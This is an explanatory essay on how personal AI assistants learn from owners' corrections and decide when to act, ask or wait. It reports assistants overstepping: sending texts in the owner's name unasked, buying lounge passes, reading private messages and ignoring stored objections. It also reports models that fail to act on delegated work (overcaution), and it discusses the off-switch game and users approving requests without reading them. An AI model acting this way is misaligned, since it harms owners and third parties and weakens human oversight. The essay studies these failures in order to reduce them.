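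The tests used in-scope, near-scope and out-of-scope requests. For example, one instruction was to answer specific Python programming questions with code alone. An in-scope request asked for a simple queue in Python. A near-scope request asked whether Python or Julia was more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but doesn't call for code. An out-of-scope request asked when the Haitian revolution began. A perfect method would score 1 in the middle column of the table and 0 in the last.

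| Method | Follows the feedback where it applies | Changes behaviour where it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Retrain the model on in-scope and other examples (C3PO) | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt in the first row already told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. When the model had to reason about relevance first, unwanted changes fell by half, but compliance also fell by about 40%. An assistant can't rely on a general reminder to apply its rules only where they're relevant.

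C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues developed, uses GPT-4 to write in-scope and near-scope requests and takes out-of-scope ones from an existing collection. The model answers them all, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

*L* = *L*<sub>DPO</sub>(in-scope) + *λ*₁ *L*<sub>SFT</sub>(out-of-scope) + *λ*₂ *L*<sub>SFT</sub>(near-scope)

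The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give its revised answers instead of its original ones. The other two rise as the model changes its answers to requests that the feedback doesn't cover, and the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how strongly training penalises those changes.

Mistral 7B is far weaker than the models in current assistants, so these scores are little evidence of how often today's systems overgeneralise. The near-scope request is still worth including in tests. An assistant that asks before texting Anna and files receipts without asking may still have learned the wrong rule, and a case such as the draft or the calendar entry is more likely to reveal it.

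### Learning from edits and corrections

Retraining a model for every owner would also be impractical. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining is expensive and that the original model's safety tests may not hold for the retrained one. They left the model unchanged and stored descriptions of what each user liked.

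CIPHER learns from users' edits to its drafts. When an edit exceeds a set size, a language model infers a preference that would explain it. CIPHER stores a description of that preference with a numerical representation of the context. For the next draft, it finds the most similar earlier contexts and uses the preferences stored with them, so an informal style learned from emails to family need not spread to emails to colleagues. Users can read and correct the descriptions. In tests on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods.

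An edit can still mislead an assistant about permission. Suppose the owner changes the drafted correction to Anna from "Please ignore my last message" to "Ignore that, my assistant got carried away! See you Thursday x". The assistant can learn from this how she writes to her sister, but not whether it may write to Anna unasked. CIPHER also treats an unedited draft as confirmation of the preference behind it. That makes sense when the user reads every draft, but an assistant that applied the same rule to its actions would count a text the owner never noticed as one she approved.

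*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks questions before acting, takes corrections afterwards, and saves what it learns from both in a memory for each user. In the paper's illustration, an agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke. The next day it brings her Coke again when she is sleepy, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then her taste has changed to coffee.

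They also derived a limit on how many mistakes such an agent should make. Ignoring constant factors, the expected number over *T* tasks is at most

*K* + *γT* / *m*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *K* is the number of times the user's preferences change, *γ* is the share of tasks in which the agent can't tell what the user wants, and *k* is the number of questions it asks in each of those. Each question divides the remaining chance of error by *m*, the number of equally informative answers. For example, with 200 tasks, 30% of them unclear, and one yes-or-no question for each, the second part comes to 30. A second question halves it to 15. Without corrections, an agent whose user changes her mind can go on making mistakes for as long as it works for her.

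The term *K* rests on the assumption that one correction puts the memory right, including the scope of the preference. After Kate's first correction, an agent that stored "prefers tea" instead of "prefers tea when sleepy" would have been wrong again once she was no longer sleepy.

Liang and colleagues tested the approach with 40 simulated users who asked a robot to fetch or put away objects. Halfway through, all the users' preferences changed. The agents had a chance to adapt and were then tested without further questions or corrections. Agents without memory succeeded in 44.8% of the final tasks. Agents that had only been able to ask questions before acting did worse, at 35.7%, because they relied on their notes from the first half instead of asking again. Corrections after the action raised success to 68.3%, and corrections plus questions raised it to 68.8%. Outdated notes are not always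 worse than none. In a second test, on shopping, agents that could only ask beforehand succeeded 56.0% of the time, against 27.0% for those without memory. But an assistant that is confident in a stored rule has no reason to check it unless the user corrects it, so it will keep asking the owner about dentists after she has stopped caring.

### What memory systems keep and lose

A rebuke like the owner's is about how she wants to be helped, while most memory tests cover facts and tastes. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built MemPABench to test preferences about how an assistant helps. It covers 14 preferences, including how much an assistant may do before it gets approval, whether it should contact the user unprompted, and how it should ask for missing information.

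The four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Li and colleagues changed the names, workplaces and locations so that a model couldn't guess the preferences from knowing the shows. Each user has 28 settings, two for each preference. One applies to work and the other to personal life, though the two are often the same.

Each user goes through 99 sessions over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the assistant carries out tasks with tools, and the user reacts to how it does them but never names a setting. In the other five, which follow a script, the consequence of something the assistant does makes the user change one preference. Short test tasks then require the assistant to choose a setting, and the choice counts as correct only if it matches what the user currently wants.

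Li and colleagues ran four models with four memory systems. In one system, a model condenses older conversation into a file named MEMORY.md, much like OpenClaw's, and the assistant reads the whole file every time. The other three are retrieval systems, which keep separate entries and show the assistant only those that best match the user's latest message. Simple RAG stores the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS are more elaborate products. For comparison, the researchers also ran the models with no memory, and with the correct setting supplied in the prompt.

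| Memory | Correct setting | Correct for both work and personal life, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Memory file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time, so four months of reactions gave the retrieval systems practically no benefit. The memory file did help, by 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). The bottom row rules out the explanation that the models couldn't understand the settings.

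### An objection that three systems stored and never showed

Li and colleagues sampled the inputs the assistants received when making their choices. A preference that applied to the choice appeared in 60 of 111 inputs with the memory file, but in only 7 of 334 with the retrieval systems. The retrieval systems mostly returned the topics of earlier tasks, who was involved and when they took place.

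In one case, a user had objected at work to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four systems stored the objection. Later the assistant, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to decide whether to contact the same user unprompted again. With the memory file, it saw the objection and chose to stay quiet. Simple RAG retrieved the earlier reminder but not the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS retrieved other events. With these three systems, the assistant chose to contact the user.

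The researchers picked this case for close study, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does. A complaint about being interrupted shares few words with the next thing worth interrupting someone for, so a memory search can miss it. The model then reverts to its default behavior, and without memory, all four models chose to contact users unprompted in more than 80% of tests.

For the dinner rule, this is a strong reason to keep restrictions in a short file that the assistant always reads. A search prompted by an email about a leaking tap might never find the rule "Don't write to people as me."

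### A preference in the wrong part of life

The memory file clearly made a different error more common, in which assistants carried a preference from one context into another. When a user wanted one thing at work and another in personal life, assistants with the file did this in 26.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% without memory. They also got both contexts right less often, in 14.4% of cases against 21.8%, but that difference could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 17.1 points worse to 1.4 points better.

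In one example, a user asked the assistant during a personal session to deal with one task at a time. The file listed this under a general heading, as if it applied everywhere, and listed the user's later correction at work as a small exception for closely related items. In a later work test, where the user wanted several topics handled together, three of the four models chose to handle them one at a time on every attempt.

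The mistake happened when the preference was written down without the context of the original request. In the same way, an owner who said "don't message my family without asking" could find her assistant asking about every work email because its note didn't mention family.

The models also did worse on preferences about actions than on preferences about wording. Without memory, they chose correctly 40.3% of the time when a preference concerned what the assistant did, which is worse than random choice, and 56.6% of the time when it concerned how a reply read. The memory file raised these figures to 54.3% and 62.9%. A more capable model may not help much, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average on this test despite having the highest general score of the models with a published one.

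The test had only four users, all simulated sitcom characters. It also made the choice easier by stopping the assistant at the right moment and listing the options, which doesn't happen when a real assistant is about to text someone.

For five settings, such as keeping replies short or leaving out the reasoning, only 60% of replies followed the setting well, even when the assistant had chosen it correctly. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

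### From a remembered correction to a followed one

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured this gap between having a correction and acting on it. In 32 long transcripts of one person working with coding agents over about two months, they found 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with something the person had corrected. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. The tasks didn't mention the person's preferences. They gave six models the person's earlier corrections in different forms.

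| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus checks on what the agent did | 70.1% |

People wrote the text rules by hand, and the rules were clear and correct, so poor note-taking doesn't explain why the agents followed only 55.0% of them. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to carry it out, while others treated it as less important than finishing the job. Picking out the relevant rules made no difference, but checking the agents' behaviour raised compliance by about 16 points.

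Zhou and colleagues then built TellOnce, a system that automatically turns corrections into such rules and checks. It first looks for a possible correction in each user message. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to, but any rule must be based on exact quotations from the user. It then decides whether the correction should last.

| The user's words | What TellOnce does |
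|---|---|
| "Refactor this file" | Treats it as a task and stores nothing |
| "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" | Applies it now and stores nothing |
| "In this project, do not add new dependencies" | Stores a rule for that project |
| "Be detailed this time", after an earlier request to be concise | Leaves the stored preference alone |
| "From now on, be more detailed" | Changes the stored preference |

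If the system can't determine the behaviour or its scope, it creates no lasting rule. "Don't you ever do that again" would presumably fail this test because it doesn't identify the behaviour, but her later sentence, "Don't write to people as me without asking", would pass.

For each lasting correction, TellOnce extracts the behaviour, the scope, and any conditions and exceptions. It compares the result with its existing rules and may reuse, revise, replace or split one before adding another. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies. TellOnce removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. If the file in the sitcom example had worked this way, the preference for one task at a time would at least have had a field for where it applied.

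TellOnce then prepares a check for the rule. Ordinary code can test simple rules that have no conditions, for example by counting words. Other rules need a language model to judge whether they were followed. To test the check, TellOnce writes three to nine examples of obeying the rule, breaking it and falling outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers, and TellOnce activates the check only if all the labels and trial results agree. A clear rule without a reliable check remains as guidance, and an ambiguous rule stays switched off.

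During later tasks, the system shows the agent the relevant rules and can check a proposed action, a finished file or a draft reply. It can block an action or request a revision, but it cannot undo a completed action. The user's current instructions override stored rules.

### How well TellOnce works

Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce on two existing sets of tasks, ClawArena and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. Three simulated users corrected the agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the share of answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems.

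| Tasks | Model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

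The agents completed the tasks about as well as before. On ClawArena, much of the gain came from the checks. When GPT-5.6 Luna received the same relevant rules only as text, it broke a preference in 49.8% of answers, compared with 34.7% with the full system. On MemoryArena, where text alone already worked fairly well, the checks improved the result by less than three points.

These results are the best evidence so far that a system can turn a correction into later behaviour. However, the diagnostic used one person's history, and the larger tests used simulated users, who probably correct an agent more clearly and consistently than an angry person would. The tasks were coding, office-style work and trip planning, and none involved texting a user's family. TellOnce also used extra computation that the researchers did not match across the systems. They tested changes to existing rules mainly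 in small controlled trials, so it is unclear how well the rules would work over a year of changing preferences.

The remaining failure rate is also far too high for messages sent in an owner's name, even though breaking a preference in a third of answers is a great improvement on always breaking it. When TellOnce's checker lacks the evidence to decide, it lets the action go ahead with a reminder. That is reasonable for a file the agent can edit again, but an assistant should hold a text message whenever it can't tell whether the owner has agreed.

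### A procedure for the dinner rule

The evidence supports a short procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole on real owners.

1. Write the rule in the owner's words, with its scope and exceptions.
2. Show it to her.
3. If a repeat would be severe, have the harness enforce the rule.
4. Test the rule on the case that caused it, and on cases near its edge.
5. Revise or retire it when she changes her mind.

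Only the owner's own words should create rules, because otherwise the sender of an email, the writer of a web page or a wrong guess by the model could decide what the assistant may do. For the dinner, the stored entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner's words | "Don't write to people as me without asking." |
| Applies to | Any text, email or calendar update that reaches another person in her name, at work or at home |
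| Doesn't apply to | Drafts, messages to the owner herself, changes that notify nobody |
| Exception | Messages she has asked for |
| Reason | The assistant texted Anna unasked to move Thursday's dinner |
| Review | Ask in three months whether she still wants it |

Everything below the quotation is interpretation. If the entry turns out to be wrong, the assistant can go back to what she said instead of reinterpreting its own summary. The reason helps the assistant handle cases that nobody foresaw, and "at work or at home" records a decision that MemPABench's memory file tended to lose.

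The owner needs to see only a sentence or two, preferably including a case she might not expect: "I'll ask before I text or email anyone as you, including colleagues. I'll still prepare drafts and file things without asking. Is that right?" If she replies, "Colleagues are fine, I meant family and friends", she corrects the scope before it causes trouble. If she doesn't reply, the restriction stands, since her original words support it.

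A stored sentence is enough for most rules. If the assistant forgets that she likes short summaries, she loses a minute. But the harness should enforce a rule when breaking it would be hard to reverse, cost real money or affect someone else. Messages sent in her name are hard to reverse and affect other people, so the harness should require her approval before any tool sends a text, email or calendar update. It can skip this step if she has already approved the message's exact wording and recipient. The assistant must also have no other way to send messages, such as a command that sends mail directly.

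To test the rule, a developer can rerun the original situation with sending switched off and see what the assistant tries to do. The test cases near the limit of where the rule applies follow the pattern Stephan and colleagues used.

| Test case | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| A work call clashes with dinner with Anna | Ask before texting her |
| Two work meetings clash | Ask before emailing Priya |
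| Moving a calendar entry would notify its guests | Ask before moving it |
| The landlord emails a question | Draft an answer and leave it unsent |
| The owner writes, "Tell Anna I'm ten minutes late" | Send the text |
| Twelve receipts need filing | File them without asking |

An assistant that emails Priya has applied the rule too narrowly, and one that asks about the receipts has applied it too broadly. One pass through the list isn't enough, because a model can behave differently on the same input. The harness could run the list several times after each change to the rules, without involving the owner.

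Most later changes to the rule will come from passing remarks. "Just send it this time" permits one message and leaves the rule as it was. "You can confirm appointments yourself from now on" adds an exception, which the assistant should attach to the existing entry, along with the user's words and the date. If it were added as a separate line, the file would contain both a ban on writing to the dentist and permission to do so, and the model might follow either one.

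An assistant shouldn't delete a restriction just because it hasn't come up lately, since the rule may be the reason nothing has gone wrong. It should retire a restriction when the owner withdraws it or when an end date she set has passed, and keep the old version where she can restore it. It can't tell from its notes whether she has changed her mind, so it has to ask her occasionally. A good time is after the rule has held up several messages that she then approved unchanged. The assistant could ask, "In March you told me not to write to people as you without asking. Do you still want that for the plumber and the dentist?"

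## When to ask permission afterwards

Under the owner's rule, the assistant asks before it writes to anyone in her name, and the harness holds the message until she answers. The rebuke is also a reason to doubt some of the other things the assistant does without asking, such as moving a dentist's appointment through an online form or paying a bill two days early. No stored rule covers these cases, so the assistant has to judge each time whether to act, ask or leave the matter alone.

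### A choice by expected value

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the decision of when to ask as a choice between uncertain outcomes. Horvitz's test program, LookOut, read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 sample messages. Depending on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be, LookOut prepared an appointment, asked the user about it, or did nothing.

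A simplified version needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the owner wants the action
- *B*, the benefit if she does
- *H*, the harm if she doesn't
- *c*, the cost of a question in her time and attention

Leaving the matter alone counts as zero. For now, suppose that the owner reads every question and answers it correctly.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* |
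| Ask | *pB* − *c* |
| Leave it alone | 0 |

If the assistant asks before acting, the user gets the benefit of an action she wants and can refuse one she doesn't, but answering takes her time and attention in both cases.

Acting is better than asking when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* > *pB* − *c*. The *pB* cancels, leaving (1 − *p*)*H* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/*H*. Asking is better than doing nothing when *pB* > *c*, which means *p* > *c*/*B*.

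Suppose a text that rearranges a dinner saves the owner five minutes (*B* = 5), a question takes her one minute (*c* = 1), and an unwanted text causes her an hour of phone calls and bad feeling (*H* = 60). If *p* is the probability that she wants the text, the assistant should act without asking only if *p* is above 1 − 1/60, or about 0.983, and it should ask if *p* is between 0.2 and 0.983. At *p* = 0.99, acting is worth 4.35 minutes and asking is worth 3.95. If a rebuke lowers *p* to 0.80, acting is worth −8 minutes and asking is worth 3, so the assistant should switch to asking. For a less harmful mistake, with *H* = 10, the threshold for acting without asking is 0.90.

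The benefit of an action doesn't affect how sure an assistant must be to act without asking, because asking first would secure the same benefit. So if fixing a mistake would be less trouble than answering a question, asking is never the best choice. A receipt in the wrong folder takes the owner half a minute to move, so a one-minute question about where to file it wastes her time, even if the assistant is quite unsure.

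Horvitz also recommends doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't find a date in an email, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week instead of guessing a day. Similarly, a personal assistant can draft a text without sending it, which keeps most of the benefit and avoids nearly all of the harm.

The balance between acting and asking changes with the situation. For example, a question is more disruptive when the owner is in a meeting. *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture by Mutlu, teaches Horvitz's choice as "act, ask or wait". It adds that urgency and a good knowledge of the user favour acting, while permanent effects favour waiting.

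### How far a rebuke should lower *p*

After the dinner rebuke, the interpretations of the rebuke that would allow the assistant to email a colleague without asking had a combined probability of 0.38. This was well within the range where the assistant should ask first, and the owner's later answer resolved the question.

A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 after one complaint can be reasonable, because the 0.99 probably came from the owner's silence, and she may never have seen most of the texts. A first rebuke shows that the earlier estimate had little evidence behind it. If she had knowingly accepted 99 texts out of 100, one more unwanted text would lower the share only to 98%.

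The rebuke should leave *p* almost unchanged for unrelated actions, such as filing receipts. It may raise *H* for related ones, because a second mistake of the same kind would damage trust more than the first. If *H* doubles to 120, the threshold for acting rises to 0.992.

### When the owner doesn't read the question

The calculation so far relies on an owner who studies every request. Let *w* be the share of unwanted requests that she approves anyway. The value of asking becomes:

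*pB* − (1 − *p*)*wH* − *c*

With *p* = 0.80 and *w* = 30%, this comes to 4 − 3.6 − 1, or −0.6, so leaving the matter alone is better than asking. At that *p*, the two options break even when *w* is 25%. With *w* still at 30%, asking is the best choice if *p* is between 0.826 and 0.976. That range shrinks as the owner approves more unwanted requests, and it disappears if she approves more than 78% of them.

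The bar for acting has also fallen, from 0.983 to 0.976, because asking first now gives less protection. The action itself is no safer than before. When the potential harm is this large, an assistant whose owner approves everything should often prepare a draft and leave her to send it herself.

### How carefully people read what they approve

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's figures reportedly show that users approve 93% of permission prompts (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) and 97% of prompts about single commands (*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate*, 2026).

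People who review requests carefully can still have a high approval rate. If 95% of an agent's requests are reasonable, a perfectly attentive person approves 95% of them. Judging how careful people are requires knowing how they respond to the other 5%, which these totals don't record separately.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and other software workers and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another objected that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

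People in the survey said they were more careful when more was at stake. 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. They probably pay less attention than they report, but their answers suggest that an owner will read a rare question about a message to her sister more carefully than the fortieth question of the day.

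Of the respondents, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. People who already let an assistant manage their email are therefore presumably more trusting than this sample.

### What happened when people set the rules themselves

Measuring *w* requires knowing which requests went too far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised the scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven served the day's goals, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

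One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged for review. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories, then answered the questions those rules produced.

| Design | Oversteps blocked | Approval prompts per person | Total time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
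| A model screens the actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of oversteps. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the screening group did not.

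The rules did little to prevent oversteps, because 114 of the 140 were "ask". Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every overstep without blocking any useful action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they couldn't know what requests were coming, but it only postponed the decision to a busier moment.

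The screening model had flagged all seven oversteps, and people still approved 46% of them. Better detection of risky actions therefore won't help much if the owner approves them anyway.

Those who reviewed every action approved 40% of the oversteps. This overstates *w*, because an action can go beyond a task and still be welcome. For example, nearly everyone accepted a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they approved 32%, close to the 30% in the example above. In the group with rules, some people had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action. When it later asked to take that action, they approved 24 of 56 requests.

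People with rules approved more than the others, perhaps because they relaxed after setting them, but they also saw a different selection of requests, so the comparison can't establish a cause. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and the whole day took about 11 minutes. Fatigue over weeks could make real owners less careful, but real losses could make them more careful. Participants in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, so an owner's sense of control is poor evidence that she has it.

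### Supervision changes with experience

As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving its steps to interrupting them. Blockchain News reports that in Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users step in when something looks unusual.

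*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust explains it at least as well as better models do. But Claude Code asks permission for everything by default, and Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), acknowledges that part of the shift may just be people changing this setting to suit themselves.

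Interrupting an agent works well enough for code, because a programmer can watch it edit a file and restore the old version afterwards. A text to Anna takes a second to send, so nobody can interrupt it. If an owner relaxed her approvals the way an experienced programmer does, she would lose her only chance to stop such a message.

### The off-switch game

Asking also has a theoretical justification. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that is considering an action and doesn't know whether a person would benefit from it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The argument runs as follows:

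1. If the robot acts, the person gets the average of the good and bad outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. If it switches itself off, the person gets zero.
3. If it defers, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The good outcomes stay in the average, and zero replaces the bad ones.
4. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

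In symbols, with *U* for the value of the action to the person and *E* for the average over what the robot thinks possible:

*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

In the dinner example, *U* is 5 with probability 0.80 and −60 with probability 0.20. Acting is worth −8, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 4. Asking the question takes one minute, which reduces the value of deferring to 3, the same as before. The owner's veto is valuable because the assistant is uncertain about what she wants, so the assistant has a reason to preserve the veto even if nobody forces it to.

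This result holds only if the owner decides well. If she mistakenly approves 30% of the actions she doesn't want, the value of deferring to her falls from 4 to 0.4, before subtracting the burden of asking her. She also has to understand what she is approving, which she can't do if the prompt shows only the name of a script.

The assistant also needs to be appropriately uncertain about what its owner wants. If it is sure that she would be pleased, it expects to gain nothing by deferring to her, even when it is wrong. A rebuke should make it less sure, but only if it treats the rebuke as evidence about what she wants.

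The person in the game is also the only one whose interests count, but an owner's approval can't justify harm to someone else. If the assistant had asked Andrew Bird before cancelling the stranger's gym booking, he could have said yes, and the stranger would still have lost their place.

Finally, the proof describes a machine that chooses by this calculation. Developers don't build language models that way, and a model can explain the off-switch game correctly and then send the text without asking. The proof shows why deferring is worthwhile, but the harness still has to enforce it when the stakes are high.

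### What asking and not asking do to trust

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of mistake. Thirty students and professionals saw records of a simulated week with an assistant and rated their trust from 1 to 5 as the week went on. In one record, the user wanted to confirm every study session before the assistant added it to the calendar. The assistant asked on day 2, but on day 4 it added a session without asking, at a free time and with no errors. In another record, the user had told the assistant to go ahead, but it kept asking.

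Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it started respecting them again. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered to just 3.43 after a lapse, although participants thought the assistant's latest action was entirely appropriate. The assistant's work was correct throughout, so the drop came from how it had handled permission.

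Needless questions also reduced trust. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that "asked the user again twice" after the user had told it not to seek approval. But participants forgave needless questions more easily than unapproved actions. When the user required approval, participants in 68.3% of comparisons preferred an assistant that asked but left something out over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% preferred the assistant that followed that instruction but did incomplete work, and the rest chose the one that asked unnecessarily but did complete work.

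Participants read about someone else's assistant, and most already used such tools, so the drop may differ in size for an owner who has spent a week repairing a misunderstanding with her sister. A drop still seems plausible in her case.

The same team tested models with simulated users over several days. When the user had delegated a task, the models made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases. For Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, the figure was 46%. These results are compatible with the 19.2% of runs in which Zhang and colleagues' assistants overstepped, because an assistant can be too timid about delegated work and too bold about a tempting shortcut. Changing its general level of caution would therefore make one of the two problems worse.

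### Predicting the owner's answer

An assistant could ask permission less often if it could predict the owner's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant might share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their decisions. The system combined each person's earlier choices with those of similar people and was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of a person's own history, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

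When the researchers kept only the system's high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%. As a rough value for *p*, that exceeds the threshold of 0.90 for a mistake with *H* = 10, but not the threshold of 0.983 for the text to Anna. An assistant could reasonably use such predictions to share a shoe size with a shop, but it would still have to ask about messages to family. Sharing data with a tool may also be easier to predict than sending a message.

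To predict when people would step in, researchers at Carnegie Mellon recorded 400 web tasks that people carried out with an agent (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026). Some people mostly watched, some corrected the agent closely, some shared the work, and others took over. Models trained on these records predicted interventions 61% to 63% better than models without the training. Users rated an agent that used the predictions 26.5% more useful, though a system like this can learn only from interventions that happened.

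### Asking more or asking less

The best argument for asking more often is that an unwanted action does much more harm than a question. In the example, one unwanted text is as bad for the owner as 60 questions. Trust also falls faster than it recovers, and an unwanted action may harm people who never agreed to deal with an assistant.

The argument for asking less is that each unnecessary question takes a minute and makes the owner a little less likely to read the next one. The second effect isn't included in *c* as defined above, although it may be the larger of the two. An assistant that responds to the dinner rebuke by asking about everything could raise *w* from 10% to 40% within weeks, making the question about Anna less likely to protect anyone.

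On the evidence so far, most assistants should ask about fewer kinds of action and insist on an answer for those. The calculation supports this because it rules out questions about mistakes that do little harm. It also supports collecting questions that can wait. In Oh and colleagues' survey, people accepted correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7% of cases, but accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even when they would have to correct it. Owners can probably judge five drafts more easily at breakfast than through five separate interruptions, but they gain little if they approve all five with one tap.

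### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also treats the choice as a trade-off. Waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid taking high-stakes actions on its own initiative that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

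The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have the model weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of an extra question. When the model uses tools, it should stay within the scope agreed with the user and avoid side effects the user wouldn't accept, especially irreversible ones.

Both documents fit Horvitz's calculation, but they leave the model to estimate the numbers. The standard "would prohibit if asked" is hard to apply for an assistant that has just misjudged what its owner would prohibit. After a rebuke, the owner's words are a better guide than the model's estimate, at least for the kind of action she complained about.

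### Levels between "never" and "just do it"

Oh and colleagues distinguish three degrees of initiative: preparing something, suggesting it, and carrying it out. A personal assistant needs a few more. The table shows them for a reply to the landlord.

| Level | What the assistant does | The landlord's email |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | Leaves it alone |
| Prepare | Does the work but shows it only if the owner looks | Leaves a reply in the drafts folder |
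| Ask | Shows the exact action and waits for a yes | "Shall I send this?" |
| Announce | Gives notice, then acts unless she objects | "I'll send this at 6 unless you stop me" |
| Act and report | Acts, then tells her | "I've told him Tuesday is fine" |
| Just do it | Acts and records it in the log | Sends the reply without mentioning it |

"Announce" saves the owner from answering, but it counts silence as consent, so if she is on a plane at 6, the reply still goes out. A countdown of this kind, suggested in the permission-policy experiment for reversible actions, would suit moving emails to a folder but not sending a text to Anna. Silence may not mean consent, so the assistant also shouldn't act when nobody answers its question.

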